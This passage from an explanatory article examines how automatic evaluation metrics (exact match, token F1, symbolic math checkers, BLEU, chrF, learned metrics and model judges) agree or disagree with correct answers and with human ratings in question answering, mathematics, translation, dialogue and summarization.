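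Exact match compares strings after light normalization. Its best-known version comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test of more than 100,000 questions by Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues. This version ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and gives credit if the rest is identical to any of the stored answers.

Even this small amount of normalization can make different answers match. A program that deletes punctuation, for example, turns "1.5" into "15". Normalization can also miss answers that mean the same thing. According to *Quasar* (2017), whose questions are scored in a similar way, human testers lost credit for entering "0" when the stored answer was "zero".

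Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how well people do under exact match by scoring one person's answer to each question against the answers of at least two others. Only 77.0% matched. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreement about the answer. A system that answered as well as these people would therefore appear to fail almost a quarter of the questions.

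### Token F1 and the missing "not"

*SQuAD* also reports token F1, which gives partial credit. This is the ROUGE-1 F1 score from the previous section (the harmonic mean of precision and recall for single words), applied to short answers after the same normalization. If a question has several stored answers, the highest F1 counts. People scored 86.8% on token F1, almost ten points higher than on exact match.

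Partial credit rewards a correct answer that leaves out words, but it can give a wrong answer the same score. If the stored answer is "Barack Obama" and the response is "Obama", precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.667. If a court's verdict was "not guilty" and the response is "guilty", precision and recall are unchanged, so F1 is again 0.667 even though the response reverses the verdict. "Monsoon trough" also scores 0.667 against the longer phrase, because it contains two of the four words that remain after normalization.

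If the stored answers are "Barack Obama" and "not guilty", the responses "Obama" and "guilty" get the same F1 score, so no pass mark can accept the first and reject the second. Exact match gives both responses 0, which is correct for "guilty" but wrong for "Obama". An evaluator can fix this by adding "Obama" to the stored answers. Both metrics then give that response full marks, and exact match still rejects "guilty". This works for names with a few common forms, but someone has to think of the forms in advance.

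### Symbolic checkers

Nobody can list every way to write a mathematical answer, so checkers for mathematics try to compare values. *Math-Verify*, a widely used program from the AI company Hugging Face, parses the stored answer and the response separately and tests whether they are equivalent. According to SourcePulse's directory page for the software, *Math-Verify by huggingface*, the program searches the response with a ranked list of text patterns, converts what it finds into objects for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and compares those objects. It can therefore recognize that the union of {1, 3} and {2, 4} is {1, 2, 3, 4}, which a string comparison would miss.

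Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four such checkers without using a person or a model to judge whether their decisions were correct. She rewrote 4,990 stored answers using rules guaranteed to preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle.

Math-Verify had the two lowest acceptance rates: 79.9% with its default settings and 53.8% when restricted to plain expressions. The two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answer pairs. Under the default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause one. A plain string normalizer had the highest acceptance rate, 95.2%. Another program, which tried string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn, accepted 87.3%. It never rejected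 an equivalent answer that it could read, but it crashed on or failed to parse the others.

Models do not produce the rewrites in equal proportions, so these percentages do not estimate errors on a real benchmark. Xin also made up 2,000 of the stored answers to cover rare forms, and without those, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. The audit still shows that an accuracy figure depends on the checker and its settings, just as a BLEU score depends on the tokenizer, but papers almost never report the settings.

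### How many correct answers the rules reject

Measuring a checker's errors on real outputs requires labeling which rejected answers were correct. In the largest studies, another model did the labeling.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that developers often use to provide rewards in training. A small reasoning model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and the checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a marked final answer. Two larger models, one from Qwen and one from xAI, compared each of those answers with the stored one, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models about only one.

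The paper's abstract describes the figure as a share of all model-generated responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The 87,000 answers are under 9% of the roughly one million responses to the whole problem set. The hand check also covered only answers that both models accepted, so it could not reveal correct answers that the models missed.

Xu and colleagues used a model to sort the errors into seven classes with 31 subclasses. Differences in natural language were the most common, followed by formatting and notation.

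| Class | Stored answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 |
| Form of a number | 10³ | 1000 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Symbols | P(x) | p(x) |

Some examples in the taxonomy are less clear. It also lists 85.71 as correct when the stored answer is 600/7, and 1.3% when the stored answer is 1.27%. A teacher who had asked for an exact value would mark 85.71 wrong. Some of the study's false negatives are therefore checker errors only if the question allowed rounding, which depends on what the test is meant to measure.

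Outside mathematics, the rules do much worse. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. A checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. It rejected "4.9 N·m" where the stored answer was "4.9 J", although the units are equivalent. It did especially poorly on lists and phrases.

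The comparison treated Gemini's verdicts as correct, and the sample contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The paper contrasts the rules' 22.2% with 78.7% for the researchers' own model-based checker, but they had trained that checker on Gemini's verdicts, which explains some of the agreement. The rules' low score is still informative, because Gemini would have to be wrong about a very large share of the sample for the rules to have performed well.

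Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, found something similar with a checker written for physics, which has a separate rule for each of nine types of answer. They used it to score 6,720 answers, 24 for each of 280 parts of olympiad problems. The rules accepted 739. A DeepSeek model then judged the 5,981 rejected answers and accepted 1,753 of them. If all of those verdicts are right, the checker accepted 739 of 2,492 correct answers, a recall of 29.65%.

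The paper also gives a precision of 1, meaning every answer the rules accepted was correct. The researchers assumed this without measuring it, because the judge never saw the accepted answers. The recall figure is more reliable. Even if one in five of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, recall would still be only about 35%. The rules and the judge agreed almost perfectly on multiple-choice letters and true-or-false answers, so the low recall comes from answers that can be written in several ways.

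The type of answer also explains why published error rates differ so much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers had an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science. Their precision on mathematics was at least 0.99. Another study they cite tested rules and a model judge on the same mathematics problems. The rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A poor model judge can therefore make more errors of both kinds than the rules, which matters when another model supplies the ground truth.

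### Wrong answers that pass

Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong final answer in mathematics, but they can do so systematically. Xin tested her four checkers on answers that were off by one. Three of them rejected every such answer. The fourth, which tries several comparisons in turn, rejected all of them when the stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. This tolerance is reasonable for a measured length but not for a count of arrangements, which must be exact. The checker's false positive rate on these answers averaged 16.0%, which doesn't show the sudden change at 10,000.

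Other false positives occur because a rule checks too little of the answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* also tested checkers for tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. A checker that examined only field names accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding checks of the tool and the argument values reduced this to 187, and only an exact comparison rejected all 500 calls.

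A response can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A checker that compares final answers gives full marks. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a false positive only if the evaluator wants to measure valid reasoning, not just the correctness of the final answer. Studies of checkers usually judge verdicts by the final answer, so a precision of 0.99 does not measure how often the reasoning was sound.

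### When the errors reverse a ranking

Rule-based checkers penalize some ways of writing a correct answer. Because models write answers differently, these errors can change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, compared three Qwen models with two DeepSeek models on 150 competition problems from the MATH dataset, limiting each response to 2,048 tokens. Under rule-based scoring, the DeepSeek models were 7.89 points behind on average. They then gave suspected false negatives to three judges from other model families, without revealing which model had written each answer, and counted an answer as correct only if all three judges accepted it. With those answers counted, the DeepSeek models were 6.89 points ahead. The 95% confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero.

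The judges saw 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 Qwen answers, so Yang and Hou attribute the reversal to the whole audit procedure and not to the scoring rules alone. Judging by their counts, though, the imbalance probably did not cause the reversal. Of the 53 rejected Qwen responses that the judges did not see, 49 had hit the length limit before giving an answer. If the other four were all correct, Qwen's average would rise by 0.9 points and DeepSeek would still lead by 6.0.

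The corrected ranking also has problems. The judges never re-examined answers that the rules had accepted. The length limit cut off 10.9% of Qwen's responses before they reached an answer, compared with 1.7% of DeepSeek's. This difference is larger than DeepSeek's final lead, so the ranking may reflect brevity more than mathematical ability.

Settings can move a score even further. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the prompt and scoring settings moved the score for the same outputs by up to 88 points out of 100. The largest change was on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object appears in an image. In one evaluation toolkit, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 88.4 when the prompt requested a single word or phrase and 0.0 when the prompt was more general.

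The new prompt changed the wording of the answers in this case, so the outputs were not strictly the same. The model began writing sentences such as "Yes, there is a snowboard in the image", which the toolkit did not count as "yes". But the model scored 86.4 on another toolkit with the general prompt, so most of the drop probably came from the scoring code rather than worse answers. On a test of reading text in images, the two toolkits differed by more than 50 points even with the same prompt. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the model's scores for all four combinations of toolkit and prompt were within 0.7 points of one another.

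Lee and colleagues instead trained a small model to judge the answers, and the POPE score then varied by only 4.4 points. The model was steadier than the rules but made many errors, matching human-checked verdicts 85.0% of the time. When the prompt suited the toolkit, the rules and the model largely agreed.

### How all-or-nothing scoring distorts progress

Exact match can give a misleading picture of progress even when every verdict is correct. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, which for a language model are words or fragments of words, and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then:

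probability of an exact match = p^L

For a ten-token answer, a model with token accuracy p = 0.50 scores about 0.001, so a test with 200 questions would usually show no correct answers. Raising p to 0.80 increases the score to only 0.11. The score then rises much faster, from 0.35 at p = 0.90 to 0.90 at p = 0.99. Longer answers make the curve steeper. With 50 tokens, the score is 0.005 at p = 0.90 and 0.61 at p = 0.99.

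This argument played a part in a dispute about earlier language models. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that seemed absent in smaller models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. When they scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many token edits separated each answer from the correct one, performance improved gradually with model size.

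Exact match is still a sensible way to grade a sum, because a result with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong. But a jump in the score does not necessarily mean that the underlying skill jumped too.

The same effect appears in newer tests that require every part of a problem to be right. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72.1% of the parts of StudyBench's olympiad problems but only 40.0% of the whole problems. The problems average 3.1 parts, so p^L gives about 36%. The actual figure is a little higher, as expected if errors cluster in the same problems. When the researchers added hints from textbooks, the score for parts rose by 12.5 points and the score for whole problems by 23.3.

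## How well fixed formulas agree with human judges of translation

The drug example shows that BLEU can score a dangerous translation above a safe one, but not how often this happens with real systems. Researchers investigate this with validation studies, which compare a metric's scores with human ratings. Most of the evidence comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose human ratings for testing metrics go back to 2008. BLEU did badly in these comparisons for years, but the results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

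### How people rate translations

WMT25, the 2025 edition, covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. Lavie and colleagues report that 14 of the pairs were rated with Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100, where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". For the other two pairs, raters used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They marked errors as minor or major and also classified them, and a formula calculated the score, generally by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A translation with two minor errors and one major error would score −7.

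People rated only half of the passages. The organizers used chrF to find the half that the systems had translated most differently, because rating nearly identical translations does little to show which system is better.

The organizers treat the human ratings as the standard. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports a ranking they calculated from automatic metrics, and says that the human ranking is more reliable and will replace it.

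A metric can agree with human judges about whole systems but not about single passages, or the reverse. Random errors on single passages largely cancel out when the evaluator averages the scores, so a metric that is often wrong about passages can still put the systems in the right order. If a metric consistently scores one system's style slightly too high, the error changes few comparisons between single passages, but it remains in the average and can put the systems in the wrong order.

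### How to calculate agreement

Suppose five systems have these average scores. The numbers are invented.

| System | Human rating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 32 |
| B | 72 | 28 |
| C | 74 | 29 |
| D | 76 | 30 |
| E | 78 | 31 |

BLEU puts B, C, D and E in the right order but ranks A, the worst system, first. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

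Here x is a system's human rating, y is its BLEU score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. For these five systems r is exactly 0, because the error on A cancels the correct trend among the other four.

Kendall's τ uses only the order. Five systems form ten pairs. BLEU and the raters agree on the better system in six pairs and disagree in the four that include A:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / pairs = (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2

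Pairwise accuracy is the share of agreements, here 0.6. If there are no ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2, so the two measures contain the same information on different scales. A random metric averages 0 on Kendall's τ and 0.5 on pairwise accuracy.

Pairwise accuracy treats every pair alike, whether the raters saw a huge difference or almost none. WMT therefore switched to soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also compares how certain the metric and the raters are:

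SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Each p is a p-value from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. It is near 0 if the scores clearly favour the first system, near 1 if they clearly favour the second, and near 0.5 if they favour neither. Suppose p is 0.45 for the raters' scores and 0.55 for the metric's. The two sets of scores favour different systems, so the pair scores 0 under pairwise accuracy. It scores 0.90 under SPA, because neither set favours its system clearly. If p is 0.01 for the raters' scores and 0.99 for the metric's, the pair scores only 0.02 under SPA.

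To calculate SPA, WMT25 averaged each system's scores over passages. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that this is technically wrong for BLEU, which should pool its n-gram counts over the whole test set. The shortcut seems to have made little difference, since BLEU scored 0.770 on SPA and 0.767 on ordinary pairwise accuracy, which doesn't need the averaging.

At segment level, WMT25 compared only translations of the same passage. A metric was right about a pair if it gave the higher score to the same translation as the rater did, or if both the metric and the rater had the pair as a tie. Formulas rarely give exactly equal scores, so the organizers set a threshold for each metric and counted score differences below it as ties.

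The control metric SENTINEL-SRC uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and matches the rater only when the rater also scored the translations equally. It scored 0.193, which implies that about a fifth of the human comparisons were ties. A metric that ranked the translations at random, without ties, would order half of the other pairs correctly and score about 0.40.

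How good a metric looks can depend on how its agreement with people is measured. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three learned metrics on the WMT25 data. Their Pearson correlations with human scores for single passages ranged from 0.17 to 0.55, depending on the metric and language pair, but they picked the translation that people preferred only 56–58% of the time. Part of the reason may be that a metric can raise its correlation by giving low scores to all translations of a hard passage, which doesn't help it choose between them.

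### How far human ratings can be trusted

Professional translators often disagree about the same translation. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), they rated Japanese translations of 97 English passages by nine systems and a human translator. Two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average. When the same translator scored a translation twice, the scores differed by 8 to 14 points. On the study's scale, a translation scoring 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, and one scoring 45 to 60 needs substantial revision. A typical disagreement could therefore affect whether a company publishes the translation.

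How the screen presents the translations also affects the ratings. The human translator came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three side by side. Showing three at once reduced the average disagreement between raters from 20 points to 17, and the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54. The task description for WMT26 (2026) specifies the side-by-side method.

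*Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on Tencent's translation models, found similar disagreement among ten professional annotators who scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them to produce a reference rating. The average annotator agreed with this rating about which of two translations of a sentence was better in only 54.7% of pairs, and the best annotator in 61.3%, even though their own scores had gone into the reference.

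A metric with 57% accuracy on single passages may therefore be about as good as one professional, although figures from different datasets aren't strictly comparable. As the reliability formula implies, noise in the ratings lowers the agreement any metric can reach. It also makes good and bad metrics look more alike. But all the metrics in a study are scored against the same ratings, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a large, consistent gap between two of them.

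Averaging more raters' scores reduces noise, but it cannot show that they are rating the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyzed 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Each panel's average had a reliability of roughly 0.8, yet the two averages barely correlated with each other (0.006 to 0.072). The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, but hardly on which system had written it. The study covers one dataset and doesn't establish which panel was right. The experts had also seen one another's scores before their final round, so the panels differed in method as well as expertise.

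Narayanan cites a 2021 study by Markus Freitag and colleagues in which professional translators used MQM to re-rate WMT outputs that crowdworkers had rated. The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowdworkers', and some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did. A correlation "with human judgment" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the judges were.

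WMT has also changed its rating method several times. According to the WMT26 task description, its metric tests used relative rankings until 2015, direct scores from 2016 to 2022, MQM from 2020 to 2024 and ESA in 2025. A metric's agreement with human judges may therefore change from one year to the next even if the metric stays the same.

### BLEU's record up to 2024

Callison-Burch and colleagues gave an early counterexample in 2006. Of seven entries in a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation, the one that people rated best came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing between machine translations of phrases and editing the result, while the other six were fully automatic.

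The squared Pearson correlation between BLEU and human ratings of adequacy was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the edited entry. For fluency, removing that entry raised the figure from 0.002 to 0.742. The six remaining systems were built on similar principles, and most had been tuned on BLEU. BLEU ranked them well but failed on the edited entry, which worked differently. In another test, BLEU greatly underestimated a rule-based system compared with two statistical ones. Based on these results, the paper advises against using BLEU to compare very different kinds of system.

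Ehud Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human ratings from 34 papers. For English to German, the values ranged from −0.43 to 0.83 in different years. A negative value means BLEU tended to give higher scores to systems that people rated lower. The formula was essentially the same throughout, so most of the variation must come from the systems, the texts, the raters and the settings. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developers of translation systems, but not to score individual texts or test scientific hypotheses.

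Even a high correlation can mislead. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed that a few very bad systems can inflate it. We can reproduce the effect by adding a sixth system to the invented example, with a human rating of 30 and a BLEU score of 10:

| | Five systems | With the very bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0 | 0.97 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.20 | 0.47 |
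| Pairwise accuracy | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Pearson's correlation rises from zero to almost perfect because the new point is so far from the others that it determines the line. BLEU separates a terrible system from five decent ones, which a developer could have done by reading a few sentences, but it still ranks A first among the five. The rank-based measures also rise, though much less, because BLEU orders all five new pairs correctly. Lavie and colleagues cite Mathur and colleagues' work when explaining the weaknesses of Pearson's correlation, and WMT25 used rank-based measures instead.

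One unusual entry lowered the correlation in the 2005 evaluation, while a few bad systems raised it in Mathur and colleagues' cases. When a comparison has so few systems, one or two of them can largely determine the correlation.

By 2022, learned metrics clearly agreed with human judges better than fixed formulas did. The report on that year's WMT metrics comparison, by Freitag and colleagues, had "Stop Using BLEU" in its subtitle. BLEU ranked near the bottom that year and again at WMT24. The learned metrics had an advantage in these tests because developers had trained many of them on ratings from earlier WMT evaluations. This is a legitimate way to build a metric, but it leaves open how well the metric will work on languages and texts unlike those in its training data.

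### The 2025 reversal

The WMT25 organizers changed the test by choosing difficult source texts, using paragraphs instead of single sentences and adding many new language pairs. The table shows average agreement with human ratings over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 acted as model judges without any training for the task.

| Metric | Type | Segment level | System level (SPA) |
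|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Fixed formula | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | Fixed formula | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | Model judge | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | Control | 0.193 | 0.509 |

At segment level, both fixed formulas beat both judges. YiSi-1, which compares the output with the reference using a neural model's internal representations, ranked first of all the metrics at 0.558, and chrF ranked second. At system level, GPT-4.1 was clearly ahead of BLEU and chrF, which were ahead of the learned metrics in the table.

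BLEU's segment-level score of 0.543 was only 0.004 higher than COMET-22's and not far above the 0.40 or so expected from random ordering. The learned metrics lost the lead they had held in earlier years, but this doesn't mean that BLEU had become a good guide to the quality of a single passage.

Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest several possible reasons. The texts were harder and the passages longer, so each language pair had fewer passages to score. The languages and the quality of the translations also varied more. To check whether SPA was responsible for the string-based metrics' strong system-level results, they recalculated those results with ordinary pairwise accuracy, but the scores hardly changed. They leave the cause open and call for further analysis. Their other analyses show that the quality of the reference translations and the presence of systems tuned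 to score well on particular metrics affected the results.

The judges' low segment-level scores may simply come from ties. A language model that scores translations from 0 to 100 often returns round numbers, so it may give several translations of a passage the same score. Each tie counts as an error if the human rater preferred one of the translations. Ties matter much less after averaging, which would explain how Claude 4 could do worse than random ordering on passages and still rank whole systems well. If so, part of the formulas' lead came from their finer scale rather than from measuring quality better.

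The organizers chose the passages on which translations differed most in chrF, which could also have helped the formulas. This left out the passages where a string-based metric would have found the least difference between translations. Nobody has shown how much this mattered.

The study also tested whether metrics could detect disastrous translations, which the organizers defined as those with a human score below 10. Some systems had translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The researchers gave each metric the cutoff that worked best for it and measured detection with F1. On Serbian, BLEU scored 18% and chrF 17%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human rater. Both formulas scored 80% on Egyptian Arabic, but so many of those translations were disastrous that SENTINEL-SRC, which does not use the translation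 as input, scored 76%.

BLEU and chrF also could not score two of the 16 language pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai, because these had no reference translations. GPT-4.1 could still judge these and had an average SPA of 0.725.

### Model judges took the lead in 2026

The organizers presented the next year's findings in October 2026. Their paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference program on Machine Translate's page *WMT26*. Hy-MT3 reproduces some of the paper's results for eight language pairs, including English to Icelandic, English to Northern Sámi and Czech to Vietnamese. SpBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller units before counting n-grams.

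| Metric | Type | Segment level | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Fixed formula | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | Fixed formula | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| gemba-poly | Model judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |

The best judges now led at both levels, even without seeing a reference. At system level, chrF was close behind, at 0.890 against 0.924 for Gemini, but at segment level the gap was much wider, at 0.601 against 0.736. Using chrF instead of the best judges would therefore lose fairly little accuracy in ranking systems but a lot in deciding which individual translations to publish.

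The segment-level figures are not comparable with those from 2025. WMT26 used a measure called Pairwise Difference Pearson, which correlates differences in metric scores with differences in human ratings between translations that a rater saw on the same screen. This measure barely penalizes a judge for giving two slightly different translations the same score. The judges' improvement may therefore be partly due to the change of measure, along with the newer models and the new way of collecting ratings.

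Language model judges didn't always outperform chrF. Hy-MT3 states that all the evaluators based on language models clearly outperformed conventional metrics such as chrF, but in its own table, Gemba-poly, which uses the older Llama 3.3 70B, scored below chrF at both levels. Tencent also has an interest in the comparison, because it uses the same table to promote its own model-based evaluator, TransRubric.

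The strong system-level results for chrF may be partly due to the choice of languages. Systems that handle Czech to German well may fail badly on Northern Sámi, a language with few speakers and little training data. When systems differ that much, a crude metric can rank many pairs of systems correctly. SPA reduces the influence of outliers, but easy pairs still raise a metric's score. A developer choosing between two strong systems for a common language pair can't assume that chrF will be right as often as the average suggests.

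### How many BLEU points make a difference

Suppose a new version of a system scores 1.5 BLEU points higher than the old one on the 100-point scale. These averages don't show whether that difference is statistically significant, or whether human raters would also prefer the new version. Lavie and colleagues used the WMT25 data to estimate a threshold for each question.

The paper tests statistical significance with bootstrap resampling, which draws many new test sets at random from the existing passages and recalculates BLEU for each. If the new version scores higher on nearly all of them, its lead probably doesn't depend on which passages happened to be in the test. A difference of 0.87 points had an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level. According to the paper, researchers commonly regard half a point as enough.

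The researchers tested whether the human scores of each pair of systems differed significantly. They then estimated the probability that a BLEU difference of a given size came with a significant difference in human scores. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the BLEU difference grows. The estimated probability reached 80% at a difference of 3.0 BLEU points.

A gain of 1.5 points falls between the two thresholds. The new version would probably also get a higher BLEU score on another set of similar passages, but the chance that raters would confirm the improvement is below 80%. The higher score could come from wording that happens to be closer to the references. Testing more passages would make the BLEU difference more certain, but it wouldn't show that the translations had improved.

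For BLEU and three other well-known metrics, the second threshold is roughly three to four times the first. Across all the metrics in the study, the ratio ranges from about 0.5 to about 18.

| Metric | Difference likely to be significant | Difference raters are likely to confirm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
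| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The metrics use different scales, so only the ratios are comparable across rows. BLEU has the lowest ratio of the four, so the gap is not a special weakness of BLEU. Part of the gap arises because human raters are noisy and WMT25 had relatively few passages per language pair, so a real difference in quality had to be fairly large to show up reliably in the human scores. More ratings might confirm smaller BLEU differences.

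The 3.0-point threshold is also a single figure for 14 language pairs and many kinds of system. It may be too strict for comparing two versions of the same system, whose wording tends to be similar, and too lenient for comparing a literal system with one that paraphrases. Lavie and colleagues warn that neither threshold replaces a significance test or a proper human evaluation. The thresholds apply only when both systems' scores come from the same BLEU settings. In Post's experiments, changing only the tokenizer moved one system's score by 1.8 points, about twice the difference that would usually be statistically significant at WMT25.

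## How well fixed formulas agree with human judges outside translation

A formula that scores an output by its resemblance to one stored text should predict quality less well in dialogue and summarization than in translation, because writers have more choice over content in those tasks. A translator chooses how to word a given message, while someone replying in a conversation also chooses the message, and someone summarizing an article chooses which facts to include. Early studies of dialogue fit this prediction. Later results are less consistent, because agreement with human judges also depends on what the judges compared the outputs with and how much the outputs differed in quality.

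### Why a wider range of good answers should weaken agreement

A simplified model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose half of all outputs are good and half are bad. Each prompt has K equally good answers with no words in common, and the reference is one of them. A good output is equally likely to be any of the K. The formula gives 1 to an output that matches the reference and 0 to any other, so a good output scores 1 with probability 1/K and a bad one always scores 0. The correlation between score and quality is then:

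r = 1 / √(2K − 1)

With one acceptable answer, the correlation with human judges is 1. It falls to 0.58 with two, 0.33 with five and 0.10 with fifty. In practice, acceptable answers usually share some words, so the correlation should fall less steeply.

Under this model, comparisons of whole systems are more reliable. If 80% of one system's outputs are good and 60% of another's, their average scores are 0.8/K and 0.6/K, and the better system ranks first given enough prompts. But this assumes that both systems choose among the good answers in the same way. Suppose the weaker system has learned the references' style and gives the reference answer in half of its good outputs, while the stronger system gives it in a tenth. The weaker system then averages 0.30 and the stronger one 0.08, and adding prompts won't correct the ranking.

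### Dialogue and text generated from data

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. A model's reply, which accepts and mentions a new film about Turing, is just as sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

"How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System" compared several metrics with human ratings of single responses, using one reference for each. The conversations were casual exchanges on Twitter and technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. BLEU-2 counts only single words and pairs of adjacent words.

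| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The Twitter sample had 100 responses, so a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be chance. BLEU exceeded that level on Twitter, but none of the metrics showed a significant correlation on Ubuntu. Noisy ratings probably don't explain this, because two halves of the judging panel agreed with each other at about 0.95. The paper also gives a Pearson correlation of exactly 1.0 between the halves, which is hard to believe, so the true agreement may have been lower.

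Even BLEU-2's modest correlation with human ratings on Twitter depended partly on matches between very common words and punctuation. When the researchers removed these, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Responses close to the reference in length also scored higher on BLEU-1, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the others, although people rated the two groups almost equally (2.66 and 2.57).

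In 2017, Jekaterina Novikova and colleagues studied text generated from data, such as a sentence describing a restaurant from a list of its features. They found that overlap metrics correlated poorly with human judgments, according to *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025). The metrics could identify poor systems but had trouble separating medium-quality outputs from good ones. This would make sense if poor outputs leave out facts, and therefore the words that express them. Once an output includes all the facts, the rest of its score depends mostly on wording.

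### Summaries: what the raters compared them with

In 2021 Alexander Fabbri and colleagues published SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. According to *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023), experts and crowdworkers rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A single ROUGE score cannot represent all four qualities.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) cites SummEval as evidence that experts' and crowdworkers' ratings can be almost uncorrelated. To make ratings more reliable, the researchers split each reference summary into short facts and had crowdworkers check which ones a system's summary contained. A summary with six of eight facts would score 0.75. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers in SummEval.

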